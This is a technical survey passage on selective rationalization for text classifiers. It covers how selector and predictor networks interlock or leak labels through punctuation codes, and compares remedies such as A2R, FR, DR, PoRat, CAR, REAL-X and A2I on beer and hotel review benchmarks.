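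Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, describe the same process from the selector's side. At each step, the selector picks the mask with the lowest expected loss for the current predictor, so over time it learns to exploit weaknesses in the predictor that people can't see. They add that maximising mutual information does not protect against this if the two networks start with biases, for example from pretraining.

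### Provoking the collapse, and recognising it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues test whether a method can escape a bad state by deliberately starting it in one. They first train the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on only the first sentence of each beer review. Then they add a new selector and train the two together on aroma or palate labels. The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, and it contains the human-highlighted evidence for aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews and for palate in 0.2%.

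After 10 epochs of skewed pretraining on aroma, the standard system, which follows the 2016 design, picked the first sentence in 14.5% of reviews, and its rationales had an F1 of 61.5 against the human highlights. After 20 epochs, it picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews and its F1 was 11.0. Its accuracy fell much less, from 82.6% to 76.8%. On palate, after 20 epochs it picked the first sentence every time, with an F1 of 0.6 and an accuracy of 75.6%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen a slightly worse classifier and missed that its explanations had become worthless.

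In a second test, each training review began with a comma or a full stop, and the choice of mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. The real evidence allows higher accuracy, so a system that learned to select the first sentence would be relying on a weaker clue. With an 80% match, the standard system picked the first sentence in 99.9% of aroma reviews, and its F1 was 3.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, who developed *FR*, skew the selector instead. They pretrain it to select the first word of a review for one label and skip it for the other, so the predictor can work out the label from the position of the selected words. They stop pretraining when this signal matches the label in a chosen share of reviews, then train both networks together on palate labels. When the signal initially matched the label in about 75% of reviews, the standard system ended with an accuracy of 87.6% and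 an F1 of 8.8. When the initial share was 63%, its F1 was 43.9 and its accuracy was no higher.

These are artificial starting points, and the effect is usually milder in ordinary training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard system, trained on aroma or palate labels, picked sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during its first seven epochs. They saw no severe interlocking with appearance labels. Still, these experiments suggest warning signs such as the same few punctuation marks or function words in many rationales, selections that cluster at the start of the text regardless of the topic, and F1 that stays low while accuracy is good. A builder can check for the first two without human highlights after every epoch, before the selector has settled.

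### Giving the predictor access to the rest of the text

The remedy from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, called A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor, which receives the whole review with each word weighted by attention. The selector produces one set of attention weights, and the system uses them twice. They weight the words for the second predictor, and they also determine which words the ordinary predictor receives. Training then works as follows:

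1. The ordinary predictor lowers its own prediction loss plus λ times the disagreement between the two predictors.
2. The selector and the attention predictor lower the attention predictor's loss plus λ times the same disagreement.
3. At test time, the system drops the attention predictor and keeps only the ordinary one, so the label still depends on nothing but the rationale.

Even if the selector gives the phrase about smell a weight of only 0.05, the attention predictor still receives it and can learn that it matters. Training then pushes the selector to increase that weight. The disagreement term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when they agree. If the attention predictor gives a negative label a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary predictor, which receives only a full stop, gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10 nats. The selector can reduce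 it by passing on words that let the ordinary predictor make the same prediction.

Neither part is enough alone. A powerful attention predictor might undo the weighting and use words with low weights as easily as words with high ones, in which case almost any positive weights would work. The disagreement term ties the weights to what the ordinary predictor can use. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the attention loss has no separate minima under certain assumptions, but they say some of these may not be verifiable in practice. After 20 epochs of skewed pretraining on palate, A2R failed as completely as the standard system, with an F1 of 0.6. It also failed when they set λ to zero, so that the selector learned from the attention predictor alone, which in theory should not interlock. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to undo the pretraining.

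In ordinary training with whole-sentence selections, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but hardly changed it on appearance (72.8 to 72.9). On film reviews, where both systems picked single words under the same length limit, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9. A2R's precision on these reviews was 48.7%, much higher than the 19% or so expected from random selection, given the share of words that people had highlighted.

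In *FR*, short for "folded rationalization", the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal vectors. There is no extra predictor. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small selector layer on top picks the words. The same encoder then processes the selected words, and a small predictor layer assigns the label. Because the encoder learns from full reviews as well as extracts, it is harder for the predictor to specialise in full stops. Sharing also removes most of the difference in learning speed between the selector and predictor.

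Liu, Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem. They call a word uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged, and they argue that an optimally trained FR predictor gives the same output for every rationale made only of such words. Choosing one full stop over another would then not help the selector. But the theorem assumes optimal training, and interlocked systems have not reached the optimum. One step in the proof is also doubtful. They infer that two internal vectors are the same because the selector's linear layer produces the same mask from both, but a layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to a single score gives the same score to many different vectors. FR's test results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

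When the skewed selector started with a signal of about 75%, FR's F1 was 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the standard system. Liu, Niu and colleagues later credited FR with the strongest improvement among the methods they list against degeneration. They also cite other researchers' warning that some of these methods can't guarantee to prevent it. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) similarly concludes that extra modules with access to the full text only partly relieve the problem. FR also has a practical limitation, since it is unclear how to share an encoder in systems that already have several extra modules.

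### Slower predictors, several selectors and noise

After Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a slower predictor improves the standard system, the same research group built this into a method called DR (*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, 2023). Zhao and colleagues describe it as using different learning rates to keep the predictor's Lipschitz constant small. The Lipschitz constant K limits how far a network's output can change when its input changes:

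|predictor(a) − predictor(b)| ≤ K × distance(a, b).

Suppose K is 0.4 and the vectors for two punctuation marks are 0.5 apart. The probabilities the predictor assigns to them can then differ by at most 0.2. With balanced labels, the lowest possible loss is 0.51 nats, from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the vectors for "wet cardboard" and "fresh citrus" are 2 apart, the probabilities can differ by 0.8, and the loss can fall to 0.11. When K is small, the selector can therefore lower the loss by choosing words that differ in meaning, but only if the vectors of uninformative words are close together.

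In *MGR* (2023), also from this group, several selectors supply rationales to one predictor. If one selector picks full stops more often in negative reviews, another with different starting values is unlikely to do the same. The predictor is therefore less likely to rely on full stops, and more likely to receive an informative phrase from at least one selector early in training.

Storek and his co-authors inject noise between the selector and the predictor during training. This can help because noise does more damage to a fragile signal than to a phrase with repeated evidence. Suppose a selector always marks negative reviews with a full stop and positive ones with a comma. If noise swaps the two marks 20% of the time, the predictor's lowest possible loss rises from 0 to 0.50 nats. But if a rationale contains four words that each point to the right label, and noise deletes each word with a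 probability of 20%, all four disappear in only 0.16% of cases. Noise could also penalise a good rationale that depends on one word, such as "not".

### Comparing the remedies at similar lengths

The table shows F1 scores against human highlights on the decorrelated beer reviews and the hotel reviews. The figures for the standard system, A2R and FR come from Liu, Wang and colleagues. Those for DR and the newer PoRat come from Zhao and colleagues. All the systems selected about 18%, 15% and 13% of the words for the three beer aspects and about 9% to 13% for the hotel aspects.

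| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| DR | 82.0 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| PoRat, built on DR | 84.2 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |

FR and DR clearly improve on the standard system for most aspects, though hardly at all for palate. A2R scores below the standard system on palate and location. Its F1 on aroma is 63.2, down from 70.0 in its original tests, while its scores on appearance and palate are almost unchanged. For the newer tests, Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt A2R to pick single words instead of sentences. The standard system's scores also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues report 64.9 instead of 58.1 on aroma, and 61.5 instead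 of 65.5 on palate. A gain of a few points over a published baseline could therefore come from the baseline's tuning or implementation.

Accuracy does not reflect these differences. On hotel location, the standard system was 97.5% accurate and FR was 93.5% accurate, although FR's rationales agreed much better with the highlights.

The methods differ more after skewed pretraining of the predictor:

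| Method | Aroma, 10 epochs | Aroma, 20 epochs | Palate, 10 epochs | Palate, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 61.5 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| A2R | 69.2 | 46.3 | 45.5 | 0.6 |
| FR | 72.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 | 52.9 |
| DR | 76.5 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 61.0 |
| PoRat, built on DR | 78.5 | 78.6 | 68.3 | 67.1 |

The first two rows are copied from the 2021 experiments, which selected whole sentences and used a different sample of reviews, so the comparison with the other rows is rough. A sentence-level selector that gets stuck on the first sentence has almost no chance of overlapping with the highlights, while a word-level selector can pick up a few relevant words elsewhere. But the gap on palate is so large that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

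### Why BERT-type selectors collapse more readily

Most of these methods use GRUs, small recurrent networks that read a text word by word. A pretrained transformer such as BERT classifies text better, but *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, by Yuan, Hu and colleagues, reports that it selects worse rationales. On the original aroma reviews, the standard system's F1 was 41.8 with a one-layer GRU, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. FR's F1 fell from 50.2 with one GRU layer to 39.5 with BERT.

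Yuan and colleagues also counted failures, in which the label was right but the rationale covered few of the highlighted words and consisted largely of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. With BERT, the failure rate ranged from 12% to 70%, depending on the cut-offs, and was much higher than with a GRU. The 70% figure includes any rationale that covers at most 30% of the highlighted words and is at least 30% punctuation and function words. Ordinary English prose can easily reach that share, so the 12% figure, which requires a share of at least half, is better evidence of meaningless selections.

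Their explanation is that transformers mix information between words so thoroughly that, by the last layer, the vectors for "cardboard" and a nearby full stop may be very similar. A selector using these vectors has trouble telling them apart, so it easily starts with a meaningless choice, and a powerful predictor can then adapt to that choice.

To measure this, Yuan and colleagues add up the variance of the word vectors over all their dimensions. If every word in a text had the same vector, the total would be zero. In BERT and two related models, the total was much lower in the final layer than in the others. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the total would also fall if the vectors became shorter while remaining just as easy to tell apart. They also found that a BERT classifier trained on appearance labels predicted aroma and palate better than an equally accurate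 GRU did, which suggests that BERT mixes the aspects more.

The PLMR method splits a transformer into a selector and a predictor. In the main version, the first 7 of BERT's 12 layers select the words and the remaining 5 assign the label. The selector's last two layers drop words in stages, so that irrelevant words stop mixing with the others before the final selection. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and a penalty applies when its loss on the rationale is higher than its loss on the full text. At test time, the predictor receives only the rationale.

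F1 was highest when the selector had 7 layers and fell when it had many fewer or many more. This supports the idea that the middle layers are the best place to select from, though moving the split also changes how many layers are left for the predictor. Of the earlier BERT systems compared with PLMR at about 10% of words selected, CR, a method based on causal reasoning, did best.

| BERT system | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
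|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remains without the full-text terms, so it probably comes from the new selector. In a separate comparison with GRU systems at about the same length, PLMR scores 70.0 on appearance instead of 56.8. Its advantage over a rival therefore depends heavily on the experimental setup, and figures from the two comparisons shouldn't be mixed.

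When one transformer is split into a selector and a predictor, it is easy to apply the mask too late. In the formulas, the predictor receives the selected words themselves, M ⊙ X. If it receives the selector's vectors for those words instead, the label is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the rationale.

Using a larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to produce rationales for hotel reviews. Its accuracy was 94% to 97%, but its rationales' F1 scores against the highlights were 42.8 for location, 36.0 for service and 23.6 for cleanliness, all lower than FR's. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and newer models may do better.

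### PoRat: freezing one network at a time

PoRat, the method of Zhao and colleagues, responds to a general complaint about remedies that penalise or correct the predictor. The strength of such a penalty is hard to control, they argue, and it can lengthen training or create new bad stopping points. They would rather change the order in which the two networks learn. At regular intervals, training adds three updates to the usual joint one:

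1. Freeze the selector and update only the predictor, which adapts to the current selections.
2. Freeze the predictor and update only the selector, which adapts to the updated predictor.
3. Unfreeze both and update them together.

PoRat supplements the earlier remedies. In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues add it to DR for the decorrelated beer reviews and the hotel reviews, and to AGR, a method that guides the selector with an additional causal agent, for the original beer reviews. The loss also keeps the usual penalties on length and continuity. The improvement over DR or AGR, rather than over the standard system, is therefore a fair measure of what freezing adds.

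The nine datasets are the three aspects of each of three collections, two of which are versions of the same beer reviews. PoRat has the highest F1 among the methods tested in all fifteen comparisons. On the six datasets where it builds on DR, the gain over DR is 0.6 to 3.0 points. On the original beer reviews, the scores change from AGR to PoRat as follows:

| Target share of words | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
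|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6 → 68.0 | 60.4 → 68.0 | 55.1 → 63.2 |
| 20% | 85.8 → 86.3 | 73.2 → 76.5 | 53.5 → 61.6 |
| 30% | 74.2 → 75.2 | 57.6 → 63.0 | 45.6 → 46.7 |

The largest gain is 8.1 points, on palate at both the 10% and 20% targets. At 10%, PoRat selected slightly fewer words than AGR (11.6% compared with 12.4%) but had better precision and recall, so length does not explain the gain.

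For appearance at the 10% target, PoRat's higher F1 mostly reflects its longer selection. PoRat selected 13.9% of the words, while MCD, the method from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, selected 9.5%. Annotators highlighted 18.5% of the words, so a 9.5% selection can reach an F1 of at most about 68. MCD scored 63.9, close to that ceiling, with a precision of 94.2%. PoRat scored 68.0, against a ceiling of about 86, with a precision of 79.1%.

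The comparison also leaves out PLMR. Yuan and colleagues tested it on the same original beer reviews and list identical scores for several competing methods, so the two sets of results should be roughly comparable. PLMR has a higher F1 than PoRat in six of the nine cases, for example 81.9 compared with 76.5 on aroma at 20%. PLMR uses BERT and PoRat uses GRUs, so this doesn't show which training method is better, but PoRat did not have the best published scores on these reviews.

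The small gains are also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues don't report variation between random seeds for the text experiments. They do report it for a test on artificial graphs with misleading patterns, where the average score over three seeds was 28.5 ± 2.6 without PoRat and 29.7 ± 1.9 with it. The 1.2-point difference is within that spread. The large gains on palate and in the skewed test are more convincing. In the skewed test, 20 epochs of pretraining reduced DR's F1 from 68.2 to 61.0, but PoRat's only from 68.3 to 67.1.

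However, PoRat doesn't fix a weak selector. When Zhao and colleagues added it to MCD with BERT-Tiny, a very small pretrained transformer, F1 on the three hotel aspects rose by 2 to 4 points, but only to between 17 and 21. The GRU version of PoRat reached 42 to 58.

Zhao and colleagues released the paper in October 2025, while it was under review. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* published it in February 2026.

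### Does any error in the predictor stop the selector from exploring?

The theory behind PoRat depends on the advantage, A = Q − V, where Q is the estimated value of a particular selection and V is the value expected from the current policy. Like the cost minus the baseline in REINFORCE, the advantage scales the selector's updates, so the selector stops changing if every selection has zero advantage.

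Zhao and colleagues write the predictor's estimation error as ε and get

A = Q* − V* + ε,

where the stars mark the optimal values. Their first theorem states that whenever ε is not zero, the selector no longer tends to explore new selections, because its advantage is zero everywhere.

Taken literally, this is wrong. In their formula, an error makes the advantage zero only if it exactly cancels Q* − V*; any other error leaves it nonzero. An error that is the same for every selection also leaves the average update unchanged, because it acts like a different baseline.

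The punctuation example provides a counterexample. Suppose a selector chooses smell phrases and punctuation equally often, and a half-trained predictor has a loss of 0.40 on the phrases and 0.69 on the punctuation. With ideal predictors, the losses would be 0.20 and 0.35, so both estimates are wrong. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the selector's score for smell phrases is

π(1 − π) × (loss on phrases − loss on punctuation) = 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.69) = −0.073.

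The negative slope makes smell phrases more likely, as it should. With the ideal losses the slope would be only −0.038, so the errors here speed up learning. Every predictor makes errors early in training, so if any error stopped exploration, no system of this kind could learn.

A predictor fitted to punctuation is a more serious problem, but it does not stop the selector from updating either. With losses of 0.69 on phrases and 0.35 on punctuation, the slope is 0.25 × 0.34 = +0.085, which pushes the selector away from the phrases. The slope fades only after the selector has nearly stopped choosing phrases, falling to 0.003 at π = 0.01. Exploration ends because the selector has become almost certain of a bad choice, and the predictor's errors matter if they lead to that certainty.

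Zhao and colleagues' numerical example has a similar weakness. They treat advantages of −0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 as roughly zero, apparently because the true losses in the example run to 10,000. But the selector learns only from the advantages, not from the true losses, and the advantages differ enough to favour some selections over others.

Their formula can also be read as the weaker claim that the selector's gradient is zero at some non-optimal policy. This is true of the punctuation game, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues had already described such stable points in 2021. The weaker claim justifies looking for a way to escape such points, but it does not show that freezing provides one.

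Alternately freezing the selector and the predictor should not help in a fully interlocked system. If the selector always picks punctuation, freezing it trains the predictor further on punctuation. If the predictor is then frozen, punctuation is still the selector's best choice, so the selector keeps picking it.

Freezing the selector could help earlier, while it still picks smell phrases in, say, 30% of reviews. A flexible predictor then has time to learn both kinds of extract, reaching a loss of 0.20 on smell phrases and 0.35 on the others. When the selector starts learning again, training moves it towards smell phrases because their loss is lower. This may be why PoRat does well in the skewed test, where the predictor starts out biased but the selector is new and still selects many different words.

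Extra training could also explain PoRat's gain. Each intervention adds several updates on the same batch of reviews, and when Zhao and colleagues remove a frozen step in their ablations, they presumably remove its update too. They also found that varying the interval between interventions from 1 to 200 steps made little difference. Giving DR the same number of extra updates without freezing either network would show how much of the gain comes from freezing.

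## When the selector leaves evidence out or signals the label

A selection can lead to the right label and still be a poor explanation. Suppose the selector picks only "cardboard" from the invented review with the negative aroma label ("Pours a clear gold. Smells of wet cardboard. The taste is acceptable."). The predictor will probably get the label right, but a reader can't tell whether the word describes the smell or the taste, and the rest of the evidence remains in the complement.

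A worse failure is label leakage, in which the selector's choice of text signals the label to the predictor. For example, the selector could pick a full stop in every negative review and a comma in every positive one. The predictor then only has to learn which mark goes with which label. If the selector can infer the label from the full text, accuracy is perfect even though the rationale contains no evidence.

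Better training can help an interlocked system, which is stuck at a solution worse than the best one. But it may lead straight to leakage, because a code that signals the label perfectly needs only one word and has a lower loss than a phrase of real evidence that leaves a little doubt. Several researchers have therefore redesigned the game instead.

### An adversary that reads the complement

In both cases the complement still contains evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words left out. Write L_R for the predictor's cross-entropy on the rationale and L_C for the complement predictor's cross-entropy on the complement. Each predictor minimises its own loss, while the selector minimises

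L_R + λ₁ max(0, L_R − L_C + h) + λ₂ max(0, words selected − s) + λ₃ max(0, switches − c).

The margin h is how much harder it should be to predict the label from the complement than from the rationale. The last two terms penalise selections with more than s words or more than c switches between selected and unselected text.

The table gives invented average losses in nats for three selectors, with h = 0.5 and λ₁ = 1. All three stay within the limits on length and switches.

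| Selection | L_R | L_C | Margin penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smells of wet cardboard" | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "cardboard" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Full stop as a code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the margin penalty, the code would have the lowest loss. With it, the full phrase does.

Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection scheme minimises this loss. The proof assumes predictors powerful enough to extract all the information in their input. The result also helps only if such a scheme exists. If a review complains about the smell three times, a short rationale can't include every complaint, so it isn't comprehensive.

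The margin also doesn't control how the predictor uses the rationale. A selector could pass on "Smells of wet cardboard" and a full stop, and the predictor could respond only to the full stop. The complement would contain no evidence about the smell, but the predicted label would still depend on a code.

### Predicting the label before selecting

The same paper also changes the selector. An ordinary selector has to find evidence for a label without having the label as input, and Yu, Chang and colleagues blame this for some of its poor choices. Their "introspective" selector receives both the text and a label predicted by a classifier pretrained on full texts.

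They acknowledge that this makes leakage easier, because the selector only has to encode a label it already has. They measured the effect on beer appearance, with positive and negative labels, where a classifier given the full text was 87.6% accurate.

| System | Accuracy with 10% of words | Precision with 10% | Accuracy with 20% | Recall with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2016 design) | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
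| Standard + adversary | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Label first | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Label first + adversary | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |

Predicting the label first raised accuracy almost to the full-text level but lowered precision at 10% by 18 points, as expected from leakage. The adversary restored the precision and lowered accuracy by only one point. Predicting the label first therefore makes leakage more likely, and a builder shouldn't do it without some control on the complement. An ordinary selector can also leak, since any selector that can classify the text can learn to encode the label.

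A second experiment measured the leftover evidence directly. It used only the sentences about appearance, and the rationales averaged eight words.

| System | Accuracy from rationale | Accuracy from complement |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Standard | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Standard + adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label first + adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without the adversary, removing the label-first selector's rationale reduced accuracy less than removing random words. The adversary corrected this, but the label could still be predicted from the remaining words (the complement) with 73.6% accuracy, against about 50% for guessing. For the standard system, the adversary hardly changed accuracy on the complement. True complement accuracy may be higher for the systems with an adversary, because they are scored by the same complement predictor that the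 selector learned to defeat.

The adversary had a larger effect in a test on matching similar questions from a technical help forum. On a ranking measure where the full text scored 51.6, adding the adversary to the standard system raised the rationales' score from 43.6 to 48.6 and lowered the complements' score from 47.8 to 46.1. The complements were still almost as useful as the rationales. Yu, Chang and colleagues suggest that these questions contain too many informative words for a short selection to capture.

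Two people also guessed the labels of single-aspect beer reviews from only the text the selector had not chosen. They were right 63.5% of the time with the 2016 design and 58.0% with the label-first selector and adversary. They said they lacked enough evidence in 43.5% and 54.0% of cases respectively, which suggests that the second design leaves out somewhat less evidence.

Some leakage is harder to spot than a lone full stop. When Yu, Chang and colleagues forced the standard system to select very little text, it tended to pick colour words. From a positive review that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked "dark-brown/black color". They suspect the networks had assigned some colour words to each label. A reader could easily accept such a rationale, because colour is part of a beer's appearance.

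### Evidence for both labels

Reviews often contain evidence on both sides. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, extract a separate rationale for each label. Their method, CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalisation), has three players per label. For a negative aroma label, they are:

1. An honest selector, which receives negative reviews and picks evidence of a bad smell.
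2. A deceptive selector, which receives positive reviews and picks text that could pass as evidence of a bad smell.
3. A discriminator, which receives an extract and estimates the probability d that it came from the honest selector.

The discriminator minimises

−P(negative) × E[log d(honest extract)] − P(positive) × E[log(1 − d(deceptive extract))],

while both selectors learn to raise d. Another set of three does the same for the positive label.

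Suppose the labels are balanced and "cardboard" occurs in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones. If the honest selector picks the word wherever it can, the deceptive selector can match only a tenth of those selections. When "cardboard" is selected, an ideal discriminator then assigns a probability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 that the honest selector picked it. Full stops, however, occur in nearly every review. The deceptive selector can pick them as often as the honest one does, so the probability stays at 0.5 and using full stops to signal the label gives the honest selector no advantage.

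Chang and colleagues state this as a theorem. The best deceptive selector picks each word as often as the honest one does, but it cannot pick a word more often than the word occurs in positive reviews. The best honest selector therefore picks words that are more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. The theorem ignores word order and assumes that words occur independently of each other once the label is known, that the selectors pick each word independently, and that the discriminator and the deceptive selector are optimal.

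These assumptions are unrealistic for reviews. A selector can reverse the meaning of "not bad" by dropping "not", a trick Chang and colleagues warned their human evaluators about. The argument against punctuation codes relies on weaker assumptions, since a deceptive selector can copy any signal that is equally available in both kinds of review. But the deceptive selector has to learn the signal quickly enough to make it useless.

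The true label of a new review is unknown, so CAR runs the honest selector for each label and returns both rationales. It doesn't choose between them, so the user or another classifier has to weigh them.

On Amazon reviews that list pros and cons, CAR's rationales for the true label had an F1 of 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the standard system. On beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, CAR did slightly better on appearance (59.9 vs. 56.2) and palate (50.9 vs. 47.5) but much worse on aroma (40.1 vs. 57.3).

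Chang and colleagues suggest that CAR did poorly on aroma because the annotators marked passages with mixed opinions and because CAR sometimes picked words about other aspects. Their human evaluation supports the second explanation, as CAR's rationales usually conveyed the sentiment but were often about the wrong aspect. People who saw only CAR's aroma rationales guessed the sentiment correctly 81% of the time and the aspect 48% of the time, compared with 72% and 70% for the standard system.

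### Why "faithful by construction" allows all this

In all of these failures, the predictor still receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg call rationales with hidden signals "Trojan explanations", because they carry information in a way the user doesn't expect. The label may depend on the positions of the selected words, or on an arbitrary mapping such as commas for one class and full stops for another. The predictor can also treat one class as the default and assign it when the rationale has no sign of any other.

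They checked whether real systems leave such signals by having a separate network predict the system's label from the mask alone, without any words. For the 2016 design, the network was right 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews and 41% on news articles with four topics, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Even for Jain and colleagues' system, whose selector and predictor are trained separately rather than in a game, the figures were 54% and 35%.

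Text length may explain some of this without any signalling by the selector, since a mask also shows how long a text is, and length can differ between topics. On the news articles, counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the full texts, together with length, also predicted the label 41% of the time. On IMDB, however, such counts from the full text were nearly useless (51%), while counts from the 2016 design's rationales were right 58% of the time. Selection had made these superficial features more informative than they were in the original reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used them.

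Their other objection applies even when the selected words are sensible. In their example of the film about Iran, the selector chooses a negative label because of the word "Iran", but passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. They call this a dominant selector, because it makes the decision itself and steers the predictor towards it.

A complement adversary gives some protection here, because "Iran" would remain in the complement and help predict the label. CAR helps by showing both sides of a mixed review. If a selector shows only the praise, the user can't see how the selector weighed it against the complaints. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the reverse order, in which a predictor first labels the full text and the system then checks that the selected evidence leads to the same label.

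In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove that the best solution of the game can be one where the selector leaks the label. Suppose that the full input determines the label, that there are no more classes than input positions, and that every extra selected feature raises the penalty. Then the best jointly trained system selects at most one feature per input, because the selector can assign each class a position and select that position to signal the label. If the label is uncertain, the selector can use different masks to signal different probabilities.

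A word limit doesn't prevent the selector from signalling the label through its choice of words. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to select 14 words from a 145-word review, and two different selections are enough to encode a binary label.

Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case of label signalling in images of handwritten digits. L2X, an earlier method that trains both networks together, reached 96.0% accuracy with a single selected pixel per image. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits that accurately, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

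EVAL-X detects such codes with a new classifier, which is trained on randomly masked inputs that keep each feature with a probability of one half. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the classifier can learn only from the values of the features that remain. It then predicts labels from the features the selector chose. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Remove and retrain can miss such codes, because a classifier retrained on the selector's own masks can learn them.

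Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on artificial data and images but not on text. A random mask that keeps half the words on average would almost never cut a 126-word review to as few as 13 words, the length of a 10% rationale, so the classifier would get almost no training on extracts that short. A builder should also train it with lower keep rates.

The method REAL-X uses the same idea for training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor. Since the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, the two can't develop a code. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate on REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists compared REAL-X's explanations of chest X-rays with those of three jointly trained systems. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the others had average ranks between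 2.29 and 3.57.

REAL-X also addresses a medical version of the dominant selector. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. A jointly trained selector can use the test result to choose which image to pass on, without selecting the result itself. In three artificial datasets with this kind of feature, the jointly trained systems selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

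### How selection creates a correlation

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes leakage from the predictor's side. Liu and colleagues consider a pattern T that is unrelated to the label in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). The predictor trains only on what the selector g picks, which is not a fair sample of such patterns, and P(Y | Z = T, g) can be quite different from P(Y).

Suppose half of a set of beer reviews are negative, and every review contains full stops and commas. By chance, an untrained selector picks a full stop in 60% of negative reviews and 40% of positive ones, and a comma in the rest. A review with a selected full stop therefore has a 0.6 probability of being negative, although full stops carry no information about the beer. This correlation strengthens as the selector and classifier adapt to each other. Cleaning the data can't prevent this, because the selector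 created the correlation.

The experiment that prompted this work showed high training accuracy from uninformative fragments, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. Its selector received no training signal from the label, so it had no systematic way to create a correlation.

In a better test, Liu and colleagues train another selector, the attacker, to pick words from the same review that make the predictor assign the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a negative review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a positive one. If the predictor relies on phrases like "wet cardboard", the attacker will rarely find one in a positive review. A high success rate for the attacker is therefore a warning sign of a code, but not proof, because a positive review may contain a real complaint that the attacker can pick.

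The correction, which they call A2I, uses the attacker during training:

1. The selector and the attacker each pick words from the review.
2. The selector and the predictor update on the usual prediction loss. The predictor also learns to give each label a probability of one half on the attacker's words.
3. The selector and the predictor stay fixed while the attacker learns to cause more wrong labels.

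This could harm the predictor when real evidence appears in reviews with the opposite label. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited. Let P₁ be the share of reviews with the matching label in which the selector picks a certain piece of evidence, and P₂ the share of opposite reviews in which the attacker picks it. The predictor's confidence in that evidence settles at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

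As long as P₁ is at least as large as P₂, the confidence is at least 0.75.

The same formula shows that the correction does not fully prevent the selector from signalling the label with punctuation. If the selector picks a full stop in every negative review and the attacker picks one in every positive review, both shares are 1 and the confidence is 0.75, not 0.5. The code therefore still works, but its loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29 nats, compared with 0.05 for a phrase with P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.1, where the confidence is 0.95. The correction thus favours real evidence, provided that the selector finds some during training.

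The correction seems to work in practice. On the beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the standard system, but only about half the time after the correction. Nearly every attack would succeed if the predictor still had a confidence of 0.75 in the wrong label when given the attacker's words.

The table shows F1 against human highlights when the selector picks about 10% of the words. In the FR method, the selector and predictor share an encoder.

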